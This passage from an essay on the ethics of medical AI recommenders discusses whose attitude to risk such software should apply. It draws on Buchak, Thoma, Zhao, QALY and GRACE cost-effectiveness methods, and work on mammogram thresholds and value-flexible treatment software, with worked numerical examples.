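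The pilot also raises the question of who sets the norms. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. State officials defended that pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A developer told to follow medical norms would have had to decide whether to follow the regulators who approved the pilot or the doctors who objected to it.

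### When nobody knows the patient's attitude

If a patient is unconscious and nobody knows how she feels about risk, a doctor with a list of reasonable options must still choose one. Under *Montgomery*, the doctor does not have to consult her in an emergency, but the ruling does not specify which attitude to risk the doctor should use in place of hers.

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, which Mogensen quotes, anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. The reasoning is that we shouldn't expose people to risks they might not have accepted for themselves. A patient has a fair complaint if the choice turns out to be riskier than she would have liked, but Buchak thinks she has none if it turns out to be more cautious, provided the caution was reasonable.

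In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a survey of the debate, Thoma points out that Buchak does not explain why only one of these complaints counts. In the treat-or-withhold case, the cautious default gives the patient the drug at a 10% probability of disease, and nine times out of ten she gets unpleasant side effects for no benefit. If she is risk-inclined and would have turned the drug down, it is hard to see why she may not complain. Caution looks blameless when its only downside is a missed opportunity, but here it causes the patient discomfort.

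Buchak has since offered another rationale, which treats a risky choice for one person like a distribution among several. The patient's possible futures can be pictured as ten people. If the doctor withholds the drug, nine of them are at 1.0 and one is at 0.3. If she gives it, all ten are at 0.9. The total is higher without the drug, at 9.3 to 9.0, but someone who gives priority to the worst off will prefer to give it. Buchak (2026) developed this connection in a conference talk in July, arguing that it yields a general schema for taking risks on behalf of others, whether or not their attitudes are known. The schema can be filled in several ways.

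Thoma objects that the earlier version proves too much. If the worst-off possible self has a claim on the doctor, she still has it when the doctor knows that the patient likes taking risks, yet in that case the doctor should take the risk under the Risk Principle. Buchak could answer that a known attitude shows how the patient herself would settle the conflict between her possible futures. But then the argument depends largely on the patient's authority over her own life, and concern for the worst off applies only where that authority gives no guidance.

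Other philosophers in Thoma's survey disagree about how cautious to be when choosing for others. Bovens thinks that people may choose more conservatively for others than those others would for themselves, because they feel responsible for the outcome. Thoma replies that if the decision-maker is entitled to choose the risk attitude, it is unclear why she may not also be bolder than the patient. Bovens's argument also applies poorly to software, since a company's fear of blame is no reason for a patient to put up with more side effects. Hecht argues that a gamble on someone's behalf can be permissible when it might lift them above the threshold of a minimally decent life. A default that always protects patients from getting worse might badly serve someone in constant severe pain whose only hope is a risky operation. Jonker, by contrast, takes vulnerability as an especially strong reason for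 caution.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that cautious attitudes need special weight. They discuss an example in which the leader of a roped party of hikers can't consult the others and must decide whether to climb on through bad weather for a view. Some of the party are known to be cautious. Most people think the leader should turn back, which seems to support giving cautious attitudes extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to say that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm they haven't agreed to. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile procedure on a patient who has consented, even if the doctor doesn't know her attitude to risk.

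The consent example is less damaging to Buchak than it looks, because a patient who understands the odds and agrees to the procedure has shown that she accepts this gamble. Her attitude to risk is then not entirely unknown. Her agreement shows much less if she agreed only because a doctor or a program recommended the procedure, so a recommender cannot treat a patient's acceptance of its advice as proof that it used the right attitude to risk.

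Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two more even-handed defaults. One uses the average of the reasonable attitudes. If the cautious, risk-neutral and risk-inclined patients from the earlier table represented the whole reasonable range, the average value of withholding at 10% would be 0.920, against 0.9 for treatment, so this default would be to withhold the drug. The other ranks one option above another only when it is better under every reasonable attitude. With the same three patients, it would favor withholding below about 7% and treating above about 27%, and would give no ranking in between. A doctor who has to act at 10% would get no recommendation, but she would learn that the choice depends on attitude to risk.

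### What counts as cautious

Caution in Buchak's sense means protecting the patient from the worst results, which can require more treatment, whereas in ordinary medical talk a cautious doctor is often one who holds back from intervening. In *Montgomery*, for example, vaginal birth carried a much larger risk than a planned caesarean, which the court described as posing an extremely small risk to the mother and virtually none to the baby. Women who asked for the operation to avoid the emergency were being cautious, and the doctor who kept the risk from them was steering them towards the more dangerous course.

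The two meanings conflict over the unconscious patient with a 10% chance of the disabling disease. Under Buchak's default, she gets the drug. A duty to avoid causing harm without consent seems to favour withholding it, because the drug is certain to cause side effects and the doctor did not cause the disease. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use this duty only to explain popular intuitions and do not claim that it exists. A doctor also has a duty of care, so she cannot dismiss an untreated disease on the grounds that she did not cause it. Still, an instruction to "err on the side of caution" would leave a developer unsure which meaning to implement.

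Buchak's sense is more precise, since her formula gives an answer even when treating and waiting both carry risk. Suppose the drug also has a one in 10,000 chance of killing the patient. At a 10% probability of disease, the cautious patient still takes it, because such a small risk barely lowers the drug's value. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome would have taken the drug without this added risk, but now refuses it because death is worse than disability. Buchak's limit on reasonable caution rules out such extreme caution, which keeps the default from depending on remote possibilities.

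But more than one attitude is consistent with the limit, because it fixes only the weight of a 50% chance. The table applies four weightings to the original case, in which the drug cannot kill. Two of them are exactly at Buchak's limit.

| Weighting | A 50% chance counts as | A 90% chance counts as | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 90% | 14.3% |
| r(q) = q² | 25% | 81% | 7.4% |
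| At the limit: each part of the worse half counts five times as much as each part of the better half | 17% | 83% | 8.6% |
| At the limit: r(q) = q^2.585 | 17% | 76% | 5.8% |

All three cautious weightings favour the drug at 10%, so the advice in the running example is fairly secure. At 8% they disagree. The weighting in the third row is more cautious than q² about an even chance but less cautious about a small chance of disaster, so it favours withholding the drug where q² favours giving it. Attitudes like these cannot be ranked in a single order from bold to cautious, and "the most cautious reasonable attitude" may not exist. A developer could use the lowest weight that any reasonable attitude gives to each probability, but the result might be a mixture that no reasonable person holds. Stating the threshold for each decision and the harms it is meant to prevent would be clearer than describing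 the system as cautious.

The right risk attitude may also depend on how many patients a decision affects and how often similar decisions come up. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis that applies the question to therapeutic AI, agrees with Buchak that decision-makers should defer to a patient's risk attitude when they know it. When they don't, Zhou argues that someone making a rare decision for a few people may use any permissible attitude, but someone making one for many people must avoid risk. If the decision is frequent, Zhou argues, both must maximize expected utility. A doctor choosing for one unconscious patient might then give the drug at 10%, while a recommender that handles the same case thousands of times would have to advise against it.

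## The case for risk neutrality across all patients

Zhou's argument about frequent decisions is part of a wider view that software advising thousands of people should aim for the best average result, regardless of how each person feels about risk. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across so many cases, so whoever is responsible for all of them has little reason to accept a worse average result to make each case safer.

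### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a recommender advises 10,000 patients like the one in Makins's case. Each has a 10% probability of the disabling disease, independently of the others. If they all take the drug, each has a utility of 0.9, for a total of 9,000. If none takes it, each has a utility of either 1.0 or 0.3, with an expected value of 0.93, so the expected total is 9,300.

The actual total depends on how many patients turn out to have the disease. One untreated patient's result has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.21. If patients are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of their number, so for 10,000 patients it is 0.21 × 100 = 21. The expected gap between the two policies grows in proportion to the number of patients and reaches 300. Treating everyone would give the higher total only if at least 1,429 patients had the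 disease, and the expected number is 1,000. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

Even a cautious planner would withhold the drug. Applying the cautious patient's function, r(q) = q², to the total as if it were a single gamble gives withholding a value of about 9,288. The same function favours the drug for one patient and for groups of up to 14, but favours withholding for groups of 15 or more.

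### Whose decision the software makes

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine decides when it is not morally responsible for its choices. It might act for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person who used to make the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who decides how a whole group of machines will behave. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that the answer determines how the machine should handle risk.

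In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average (1.5), but many people would choose the first, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. Suppose instead that someone must set a policy for a hundred independent choices like this. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on the safe option now seems unreasonably cautious.

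So a machine that acts for low-level agents should sometimes be cautious, while one that acts for high-level agents should be risk-neutral in each case. Thoma describes three ways to build a machine that acts for low-level agents: let users set its attitude to risk, copy the judgements people typically make, or adopt Buchak's cautious default. Developers who train a system for the best average result tacitly side with the high-level agent, because such a system is risk-neutral.

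Reasonable people disagree about risk, and a government or company can stay neutral by letting each person decide for herself. Users are also closer to the harm, and may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. But designers settle thousands of cases at once, and it would be strange to ask them to ignore the foreseeable combined result. Luck also partly determines which users' machines ever face a dangerous choice, which is a reason to hold companies, or users as a group, responsible rather than the unlucky individual.

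Thoma leaves open which side should win, but concludes that designers have to settle the question in each setting, and that dividing responsibility between users and designers does not avoid it, because a decision framed for one may be unjustifiable to the other. Even on reflection, the cautious user would not welcome the risk-neutral policy as drivers might welcome a common rule that prevents traffic jams, because the policy leaves the odds and outcomes of her options unchanged and gives her the option she likes less.

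In medicine, it is not obvious who the low-level agent is. Thoma's examples include both individual users and local authorities that use automated health decision systems. If a recommender takes over part of a doctor's work, the low-level agent might be the doctor, who has many patients. For a doctor who sees 15 patients like the one in Makins's case, the cautious function already favours withholding when applied to the total. If having many patients were enough to justify risk neutrality, busy doctors should have been ignoring their patients' attitudes to risk even before they used software.

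### From the long run to the single case

A large total does not by itself show what to do for one person. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* tries to connect the two. In one example, an official must respond to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. Over 100 independent outbreaks, however, always choosing the first has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the second.

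Zhao admits that this figure may not persuade a cautious person, who gives extra weight to that kind of unlikely disaster. He therefore starts from cautious people's own preferences. Drawing on theorems about sums of independent gambles, he argues that when a series of choices is long enough, nearly everyone prefers the series with the higher average, even if they would reject each choice on its own. The exceptions are extraordinarily cautious people, such as someone who would rather lose five dollars for certain than face a one in 1,000 chance of losing ten. The choices need not be identical, but they must be independent, and none can have stakes so large that the others barely affect the total.

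The next step is to judge each choice by the series it belongs to. Zhao gives two versions. In the first, a person adopts the best plan for her whole life and sticks to it, because someone who plays safe every time ends up with a series that she herself thinks worse. In the second, each person follows the rule that would be best if everyone did. Anyone who plays safe while endorsing the rule for others makes an unjustified exception for herself.

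The first version is somewhat persuasive for a patient's minor decisions. Over a lifetime she may choose many times whether to take a drug for a mild complaint or repeat a blood test, and if she always gives up a little expected benefit for safety, she will probably end up worse off. But a severe, disabling disease can outweigh the results of all her other choices. Zhao also concedes that people with few decisions left need not maximise the average, and many patients facing the gravest choices have few left.

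The second version fits public policy better than personal treatment. A cautious patient can take the drug in Makins's case without making an exception for herself, because she can accept a rule that gives every patient the treatment that suits their own attitude to risk. Zhao's argument also sets aside cases where someone actively imposes a risk of harm on others, and it assumes that the good of different people adds up to a single moral value. That assumption is common in this literature, but a patient disputes it when she says that her treatment should not depend on the total.

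### Nobody lives the total

If no one takes the drug, about 9,000 of the 10,000 patients avoid its side effects and gain 0.1 each. The other 1,000 or so each lose 0.6. The gains total 900 and the losses 600, which accounts for the extra 300 units. But each patient still faces a one-in-ten chance of disability, however many other patients there are.

Zhao compares the long run to insurance, where a company can safely take on thousands of risks that would each worry a policyholder. But an insurer removes policyholders' risk by paying those who suffer a loss, whereas a recommender that withholds the drug cannot transfer health from lucky patients to unlucky ones. The total outcome across patients is therefore nearly certain, but this does not make any individual patient safer.

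If all 10,000 patients are cautious, each of them wants the drug, so the risk-neutral policy of withholding it goes against everyone's wishes. That policy comes out ahead only if we add up the patients' utilities before accounting for their attitudes to risk. If we apply the cautious function to each patient first, withholding is worth 0.867 per person, or 8,670 in total, compared with 9,000 for treating everyone. Which order is right depends on whether the risk that matters is the risk to each patient or the risk to the total, and the number of patients doesn't settle that.

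Thoma's repeated cases also require the same choice every time, but a recommender can advise different patients differently. If 2,000 of the patients are cautious and the others risk-neutral, it can advise the drug for the 2,000 and withhold it from the rest. The expected total is then 9,240 instead of 9,300. Each cautious patient gives up 0.03 on average, and nobody else loses anything. In the rescue example, by contrast, other people die because of the coordinator's caution.

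A defender of risk neutrality can answer that those 60 units are real well-being, and that a good doctor should regret losing them. This argument has some weight on the evidential view discussed earlier, where a patient's caution may be a poor guide to her own good. But it concerns what is good for each patient, so it would apply equally if there were only one. The number of patients matters more when they compete for treatment, either because the drug is scarce or because the health service has to cut other treatment to pay for it. One patient's caution then leaves another with less care, and whoever manages the shared supply has a good reason to consider total well-being.

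### Shared errors

The calculation also assumes that the patients are independent. Whether one patient has the disease may well be unrelated to whether the others do, but the same model produced the 10% figure for all of them, so if the figure is wrong for one patient, it may be wrong for the rest.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true rate among these patients is 7.5%, and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average is still 10%, so the odds for any single patient are unchanged. But the total from withholding is likely to be close to either 9,475 or 8,600. The chance of doing worse than treating everyone has risen from practically nothing to about one in five, and the standard deviation of the total has risen from 21 to about 350. Adding more patients would not reduce this risk, because the same error in the estimated rate would affect them all.

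Zhao gives the extreme case. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 may accept 100 separate bets of that kind. But if one coin toss decides all 100, she faces an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and has no more reason to accept than before.

This weakens the argument from large numbers but doesn't always reverse its conclusion. With the rates above, applying the cautious function to the total gives withholding a value of about 9,160, which is still more than 9,000. A larger error could change the result. If there were a 90% chance that the true rate was 5% and a 10% chance that it was 55%, the average would still be 10%, but the cautious function would give withholding only about 8,985. Someone who is risk-neutral on principle would withhold in both cases, because the average total is the same. But a developer who is risk-neutral only because they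 expect the errors to cancel out needs evidence that this happens, since a model that has been accurate on average in one hospital may be wrong in the same direction for every patient in another.

### How health systems already average

Health economists have long valued treatments by their average results. Their usual measure is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies a year of life by the utility of the health state in which a person lives it. Standard cost-effectiveness analysis divides a new treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces on average, then compares the result with a limit on cost per QALY. According to Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026), Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark and France formally use QALYs this way, while Austria and Germany do not.

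The method is risk-neutral about QALYs. A drug that gives every patient two healthy years scores the same as one that gives half of them four and the rest none, apart from any discount for later years. The method also uses average utilities. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, usually takes these from the general population. ICER's *2023 Value Assessment Framework* (2023) explains that such averages suit decisions that affect people with and without the disease, such as which drugs an insurer will cover.

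Panels that write clinical guidelines often reason similarly but less formally. They weigh a treatment's typical benefits against its typical harms and write one recommendation for a whole group of patients. They may add some caution about grave harms without saying how much, so their advice is not always strictly risk-neutral, but it still reflects a single attitude to risk. A recommender that follows the guideline applies that attitude to each patient.

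These practices are a weak precedent for a treatment recommender. An insurer that pays for one drug has less money for others, so it has to compare benefits across patients. Once it covers both a drug and the alternative, choosing between them for a particular patient no longer requires a population average.

### The value of hope

Some economists also want these evaluations to account for attitudes to risk, for example when valuing treatments such as cancer immunotherapy, which do little for many patients but give a few many extra years. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot, 2023) reviews attempts to measure what the chance of those extra years is worth to patients. Lakdawalla and colleagues, for example, asked people with cancer to choose between a modest period of survival and an even chance of much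 longer survival or no extra survival. They recommended counting this "value of hope", or raising the price limit for treatments at the end of life.

Researchers measure the value of hope by finding the certain survival time that a patient would consider as good as the gamble, then subtracting the gamble's average survival time. For the lung cancer drug nivolumab, including hope added 0.039 QALYs to a baseline gain of 0.66, or about 6%, in an analysis that used attitudes from a survey of patients by Shafrin and colleagues. Zaim and colleagues judge the evidence for including hope this way to be weak so far.

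"Hope" also has more than one meaning in this literature. In the nivolumab analysis, it reflects a taste for risk. In *Health Technology Assessment With Diminishing Returns to Health*, even risk-averse people, who generally dislike variation in outcomes, can value a small chance of an exceptionally good result. They also place an "insurance value" on treatments that make outcomes less uncertain. A recommender that treated every patient as either cautious or bold would miss this combination.

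ICER leaves hope to its committees' discussions and does not add it to the calculation, because there is no agreed way to measure it and adding it might count the same benefit twice. ICER also notes that money spent on a new drug displaces other care, which may have offered other patients hope that nobody measured.

### Risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness

Lakdawalla and Phelps proposed a more general change to how the QALY values health. Their method, generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), replaces the straight line between health and its value with a curve. If the curve flattens towards full health, a small improvement is worth less for someone nearly well than for someone seriously ill, and a treatment with an uncertain outcome is worth less than one that guarantees the same average health. The standard method is the special case in which the relationship is a straight line.

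*Risk Preferences Over Health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2023) estimated the curve from a survey of 1,144 American adults. Participants imagined being 40 years old and in reduced health for a year. They chose repeatedly between a treatment with a certain result and one with equal chances of two results, with health rated from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 100 (perfect health). The point at which each person switched from the gamble to the certain result showed what the gamble was worth to them.

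On a health scale from 0 to 1, people were risk-seeking below 0.485 and risk-averse above it, most strongly near perfect health. An improvement was worth about three times as much to someone at 0.5 as to someone in perfect health. The standard method therefore overvalues treatments for mild illness and undervalues those for fairly severe illness. It also overvalues small improvements for the sickest patients, those below about 0.22, because risk-seeking people at that level care more about the chance of a large gain.

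Mulligan and colleagues left out 397 participants, most of whom had chosen only gambles or only certain results in a whole block of questions. Many answered quickly, so they may not have been paying attention. But some may have had very strong attitudes to risk, and leaving them out would make the public look more moderate than it is.

The estimates can be applied to Makins's case if its utilities are read as levels of health on the survey's scale. The researchers fitted two curves to the same answers. The simple power curve keeps relative risk aversion the same at every level of health, while the expo-power curve lets it vary.

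| Curve | Value of treating | Value of withholding at p = 10% | Decision threshold | Advice at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (standard QALY) | 0.900 | 0.930 | 14.3% | Withhold |
| Power curve | 0.927 | 0.942 | 12.6% | Withhold |
| Expo-power curve | 0.875 | 0.852 | 6.9% | Treat |

Under the expo-power curve, the average American in the survey would want the drug, at almost the same threshold as the cautious patient. A system could therefore use one attitude for the whole population without being risk-neutral. But the power curve, fitted to the same answers, leads to the opposite recommendation. The expo-power curve has more support, because the power curve's simpler pattern described only about a fifth of respondents. Even so, a developer could reverse the recommendation by choosing a different formula, which would look like a technical decision.

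The law may favour the simpler formula. American law bars Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, from using comparative effectiveness research in ways that treat extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A power curve can comply with this rule. *Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2025) used one to recalculate drug prices from ICER's published reports. The price at which a drug was worth buying rose by 7.5% on average, increasing for severe diseases and decreasing for milder ones. Across the 69 drugs with enough data, total spending rose by only 2%.

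It is not clear that any agency has adopted the method. ICER's framework commits it only to exploring the approach, and when it announced the framework, ICER said that adopting new methods for severity and risk aversion would be premature. *The Impact of Generalized Risk Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (GRACE) on Value Assessment*, a 2026 conference poster by Yi, Meiwald and colleagues, nevertheless calls ICER the method's main formal adopter.

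A population curve would also misrepresent many of the people it covers. When Mulligan and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each respondent, relative risk aversion at perfect health ranged from about 2 to 24 across the middle half of the main group, and age, income and other characteristics predicted it poorly. A recommender could ask each patient about their risk tolerance, whereas an insurer setting a price may have to use the average.

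## Whether the software should hold a risk attitude at all

Even if a patient's own attitude to risk should decide her treatment, the software does not have to apply that attitude. It could factor her attitude into its recommendations, or it could report the odds and let her and her doctor weigh them.

### One threshold for every mammogram

In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha discuss software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images from breast cancer screening. Such software often produces a score for the likelihood of cancer, and a decision threshold turns the score into advice. Above 70%, for instance, the software might display "recall recommended", and the clinic would call the woman back for further tests, typically a biopsy. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives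 (missed cancers) but produces more false positives (recalls of women who have no cancer).

Birch and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every woman, because women differ in how they weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer. A programmer who fixes one threshold makes that judgement for all of them. If the software also does not show the probability, their doctors cannot tell which cases were close to the threshold.

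The commentary compares six ways of dividing the work and recommends further research on the first two.

| What the software does | What the clinician does | Does the woman's attitude count? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the probability of cancer | Reads the image and makes a recommendation to suit her | Yes | Worth pursuing |
| Makes a recommendation to suit her | Reads the image, then follows or overturns the advice | Yes | Worth pursuing |
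| Estimates the probability of cancer | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing her values | No | Erodes trust |
| Applies a fixed threshold | Reads the image, then follows or overturns the advice | No | Erodes trust |
| Applies a fixed threshold | Nothing | No | Severely undermines trust |
| Makes a recommendation to suit her | Nothing | Yes | Patients would not accept it at present |

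In the first and third rows, the same number appears on the same screen. They differ in whether the clinician has found out what the woman wants, and the software's developer cannot guarantee that this happens.

*Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article from Stanford HAI, where Creel was a fellow, reports that the team favours only the first arrangement, because a personalised threshold would leave the doctor out. But the commentary also accepts personalised advice if a doctor reads the image and can overrule the advice.

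The objection to removing the clinician rests largely on public opinion at the time. A Dutch study found that the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Most of the American patient advocates whom Birch and colleagues surveyed also wanted a human reader, and most worried that someone might hide the uncertainty about their scan or manage it without regard to their preferences. Patients still seem to want a human involved. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that patients are more comfortable than doctors with AI in decisions about their care, as long as human oversight remains.

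### A questionnaire, an override and a default

Birch and colleagues suggest finding out what a woman wants through a questionnaire at or before screening, like the ones financial advisers give investors. It would ask how she feels about false alarms, missed cancers and overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have harmed her), and how much she values extra years of life in better or worse health. One item asks whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Her answers would raise or lower the threshold.

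That item mixes how a woman values the outcomes with her attitude to risk. She might agree because surgical complications don't trouble her much, or because she dreads even a small chance of the worst result. This does no harm if the clinic uses her answers only to set this threshold, since both motives lower it. It could mislead a clinic that reused her profile for another decision, where the two motives might lead her to prefer different treatments.

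The questionnaire should also let a patient override her general profile for a single decision. A woman who usually cares most about avoiding false alarms could say that this time she cares more about not missing a cancer. The over-cautious patient who wishes she were bolder could also choose to be bold about one decision without changing her profile.

Birch and colleagues admit that the software still needs a sensible default threshold, because some women will not answer questions about their attitude to risk and others have no preference. They do not say where that threshold should be. Software designed to follow each patient's attitude will therefore apply somebody else's to some patients, and its developers still have to choose between a cautious default and a risk-neutral one.

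The probability may be too uncertain for personal thresholds to make a difference. If the training data were few or unrepresentative, Birch and colleagues say, it may be more honest to report a range than a single figure. Suppose the software in Makins's case can only narrow the probability of the disabling disease to between 5% and 15%. The cautious patient's threshold of about 7% and the risk-neutral patient's threshold of about 14% are both within that range, so even knowing their attitudes perfectly would not settle what to advise either of them.

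### Software that adapts to the patient

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues more broadly for software that responds to each patient's values. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which learned from cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It extracted details from a patient's records, sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked the treatments in each group by survival.

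As McDougall points out, Watson ranked treatments as if patients wanted above all to live as long as possible, but many patients have other priorities. The screen did not show this assumption, so doctors and patients could mistake the ranking for the correct medical answer. McDougall thinks the patient's priorities should determine the order of the list. A defender of Watson might reply that doctors and patients can discuss those priorities once they have the list, but McDougall thinks that is too late. The problem is worse if the software recommends only one treatment.

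McDougall therefore calls for "value-flexible" software, which would let each patient's values change the ranking. An existing approach, value-sensitive design, asks developers to identify the values at stake in a technology, but mostly focuses on values that people share. McDougall leaves open how value-flexible software would work in a clinic.

Her example concerns how to value outcomes, specifically length versus quality of life, but the argument also applies to risk. A patient who only wants to live longer might still reject the treatment with the best average survival if it was also the most likely to kill her within a month.

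The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had failed to distinguish advice from decision-making. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, reply that the way a system presents its results might still affect a patient's autonomy. They propose to test this by measuring value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices match their values. The measure comes from research on decision aids, tools that set out the options and their odds and help patients work out what matters to them. It could show whether value-flexible software does what McDougall hopes.

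### A representative or a tool

Software that adapts to a patient's risk attitude could even copy it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two ways to design AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. On the proxy model, the agent represents its user and should take risks as the user would. On the off-the-shelf tool model, the agent exists to bring about good results. Developers set or tightly limit its risk attitude, and users choose among systems with known risk profiles.

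The choice between the models depends partly on why a person's attitude to risk matters to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the client's caution was only a way of getting money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about the risk itself, she has lost something even though the gamble paid off. Similarly, suppose a doctor withholds the drug from the cautious patient when her probability of disease is 10%, and her condition turns out to be harmless. On the first view, she is better off because she has avoided the side effects. On the second, she has also run a risk she did not want.

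Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors, and they note that a doctor need not order every possible test for a very cautious patient. The proxy model therefore fits treatment software less naturally than it fits an assistant that writes emails in its user's name. Treatment software that advises a conscious patient does not act in her place. It comes closer to doing so when it chooses for an unconscious patient, but her risk attitude is also hardest to find out then.

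Retirement funds illustrate the tool model. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab comparing how three portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one would have returned 8.1% a year, with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10%, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An investor can compare these figures without knowing any decision theory, and the experts have already excluded extreme options such as an all-stock portfolio.

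A developer could offer a similar menu for Makins's case. Suppose the software advises 2,000 patients in four equal groups, whose probabilities of the disabling disease are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The results are expected values.

| Version | Decision threshold | Patients treated | Side effects for no benefit | Disease left untreated | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7% | 1,500 | 1,150 | 25 | 0.916 |
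| Risk-neutral | 14% | 1,000 | 700 | 75 | 0.924 |
| Risk-inclined | 27% | 500 | 300 | 175 | 0.914 |

Compared with the risk-neutral version, the cautious one causes side effects without any benefit in 450 more people and leaves 50 fewer with an untreated disease. A patient could say which version she prefers without anyone estimating her function r. But this helps only if she gets to choose. If a hospital buys one version for everybody, it applies its own risk attitude to every patient. The table also reports totals for a large group, which may lead a patient to choose the version with the best average outcome.

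Several designs fall between a pure proxy and a single fixed attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention systems that copy the user's attitude except where it is unreasonable, and systems that start from a default and move partway towards her attitude. They also mention matching a system to the typical attitude of the user's demographic group. That looks unpromising for health, because demographic characteristics predicted risk aversion poorly in the survey by Mulligan and colleagues.

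### Leaving the attitude to the conversation

Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, agrees with McDougall that treatment software can contain values that conflict with the patient's. DreaMed Advisor Pro, for example, recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar. Good control helps prevent damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but pursuing it can make blood sugar fall dangerously low, and some patients would prioritize avoiding that.

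But Hatherley thinks feeding patients' values into the software could be worse than the problem it is supposed to solve. Preferences change, so a stored profile may be out of date. Patients may believe the software knows what they want better than they do. Clinicians may trust its profile over a patient's own account, or assume its advice suits her because it was given her answers. Clinicians may also stop doing the cognitive and emotional work of talking with patients, finding out what they care about and agreeing on the aims of treatment.

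Hatherley would instead leave the software's values as they are and tell the patient about them. He borrows a model of shared decision-making from the physician Glyn Elwyn and colleagues, in which doctor and patient discuss what choices there are, go through the options in detail, and then decide. The software would give its recommendation only at the last stage.

But telling a patient which values the software contains may not help her much. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a patient, Alice, who would accept severe discomfort from chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. Software designed to maximise years of life seems to suit her, but it might still recommend palliative care, and it might estimate that even chemotherapy would not give her enough time. Her doctor cannot tell from the software's goal alone whether to follow its advice.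 Similarly, a cautious patient who learns that a recommender is risk-neutral still does not know whether her caution would change its advice. In Makins's case, her caution would change the advice at a 10% probability of disease but not at 5%.

Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, a commentary on Makins, object to treating a risk attitude as something to identify and then obey. They write mainly about mental health care, where they think it is difficult and potentially unethical to ask patients about their risk attitudes and how they feel about having them. They also think deference can make clinicians less curious about what a patient prefers and desires. They favour a relational understanding of autonomy, in which relationships help people direct their own lives. Suppose a patient says she will never risk coming off her medication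 again. A questionnaire would record her as cautious, but a curious doctor would ask what happened last time, and might learn that she came off it alone and would be willing to try again with support.

Makins could accept most of this, since a doctor has to learn a patient's attitude before deferring to it. The objection is harder to answer for software that receives a score, because the score doesn't include the reasons behind it.

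In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), Weinstein, a surgeon who also works for Microsoft, and the physician Ogan Gurel make the related argument that AI can calculate probabilities but cannot determine what they mean to a particular person. In one case, a friend who had consulted two doctors and an AI tool wanted to know what to do, but paused for a long time when asked what mattered most. In another, an AI symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure for a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. The teacher wanted above all to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring served those aims better. Weinstein and Gurel conclude that AI should inform decisions without replacing the people who make them.

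The teacher's case does not support the "ever" in the title, because the symptom checker lacked two facts that the teacher could have typed in. The friend's long pause is better evidence for the paper's view, because it suggests that some patients have no settled preference until somebody asks. A questionnaire might record such a patient's hasty answer as a settled preference. But software could also ask and wait for an answer, which a doctor with ten minutes might not do.

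Hatherley's worry about lost conversations applies only where doctors would otherwise have had them. A questionnaire might even lead a doctor who was never going to ask about risk to start asking. The danger is greatest in clinics where doctors already discuss risk well. Researchers could test the worry, because it is a prediction about how clinicians will behave.

### Why a bare probability also steers

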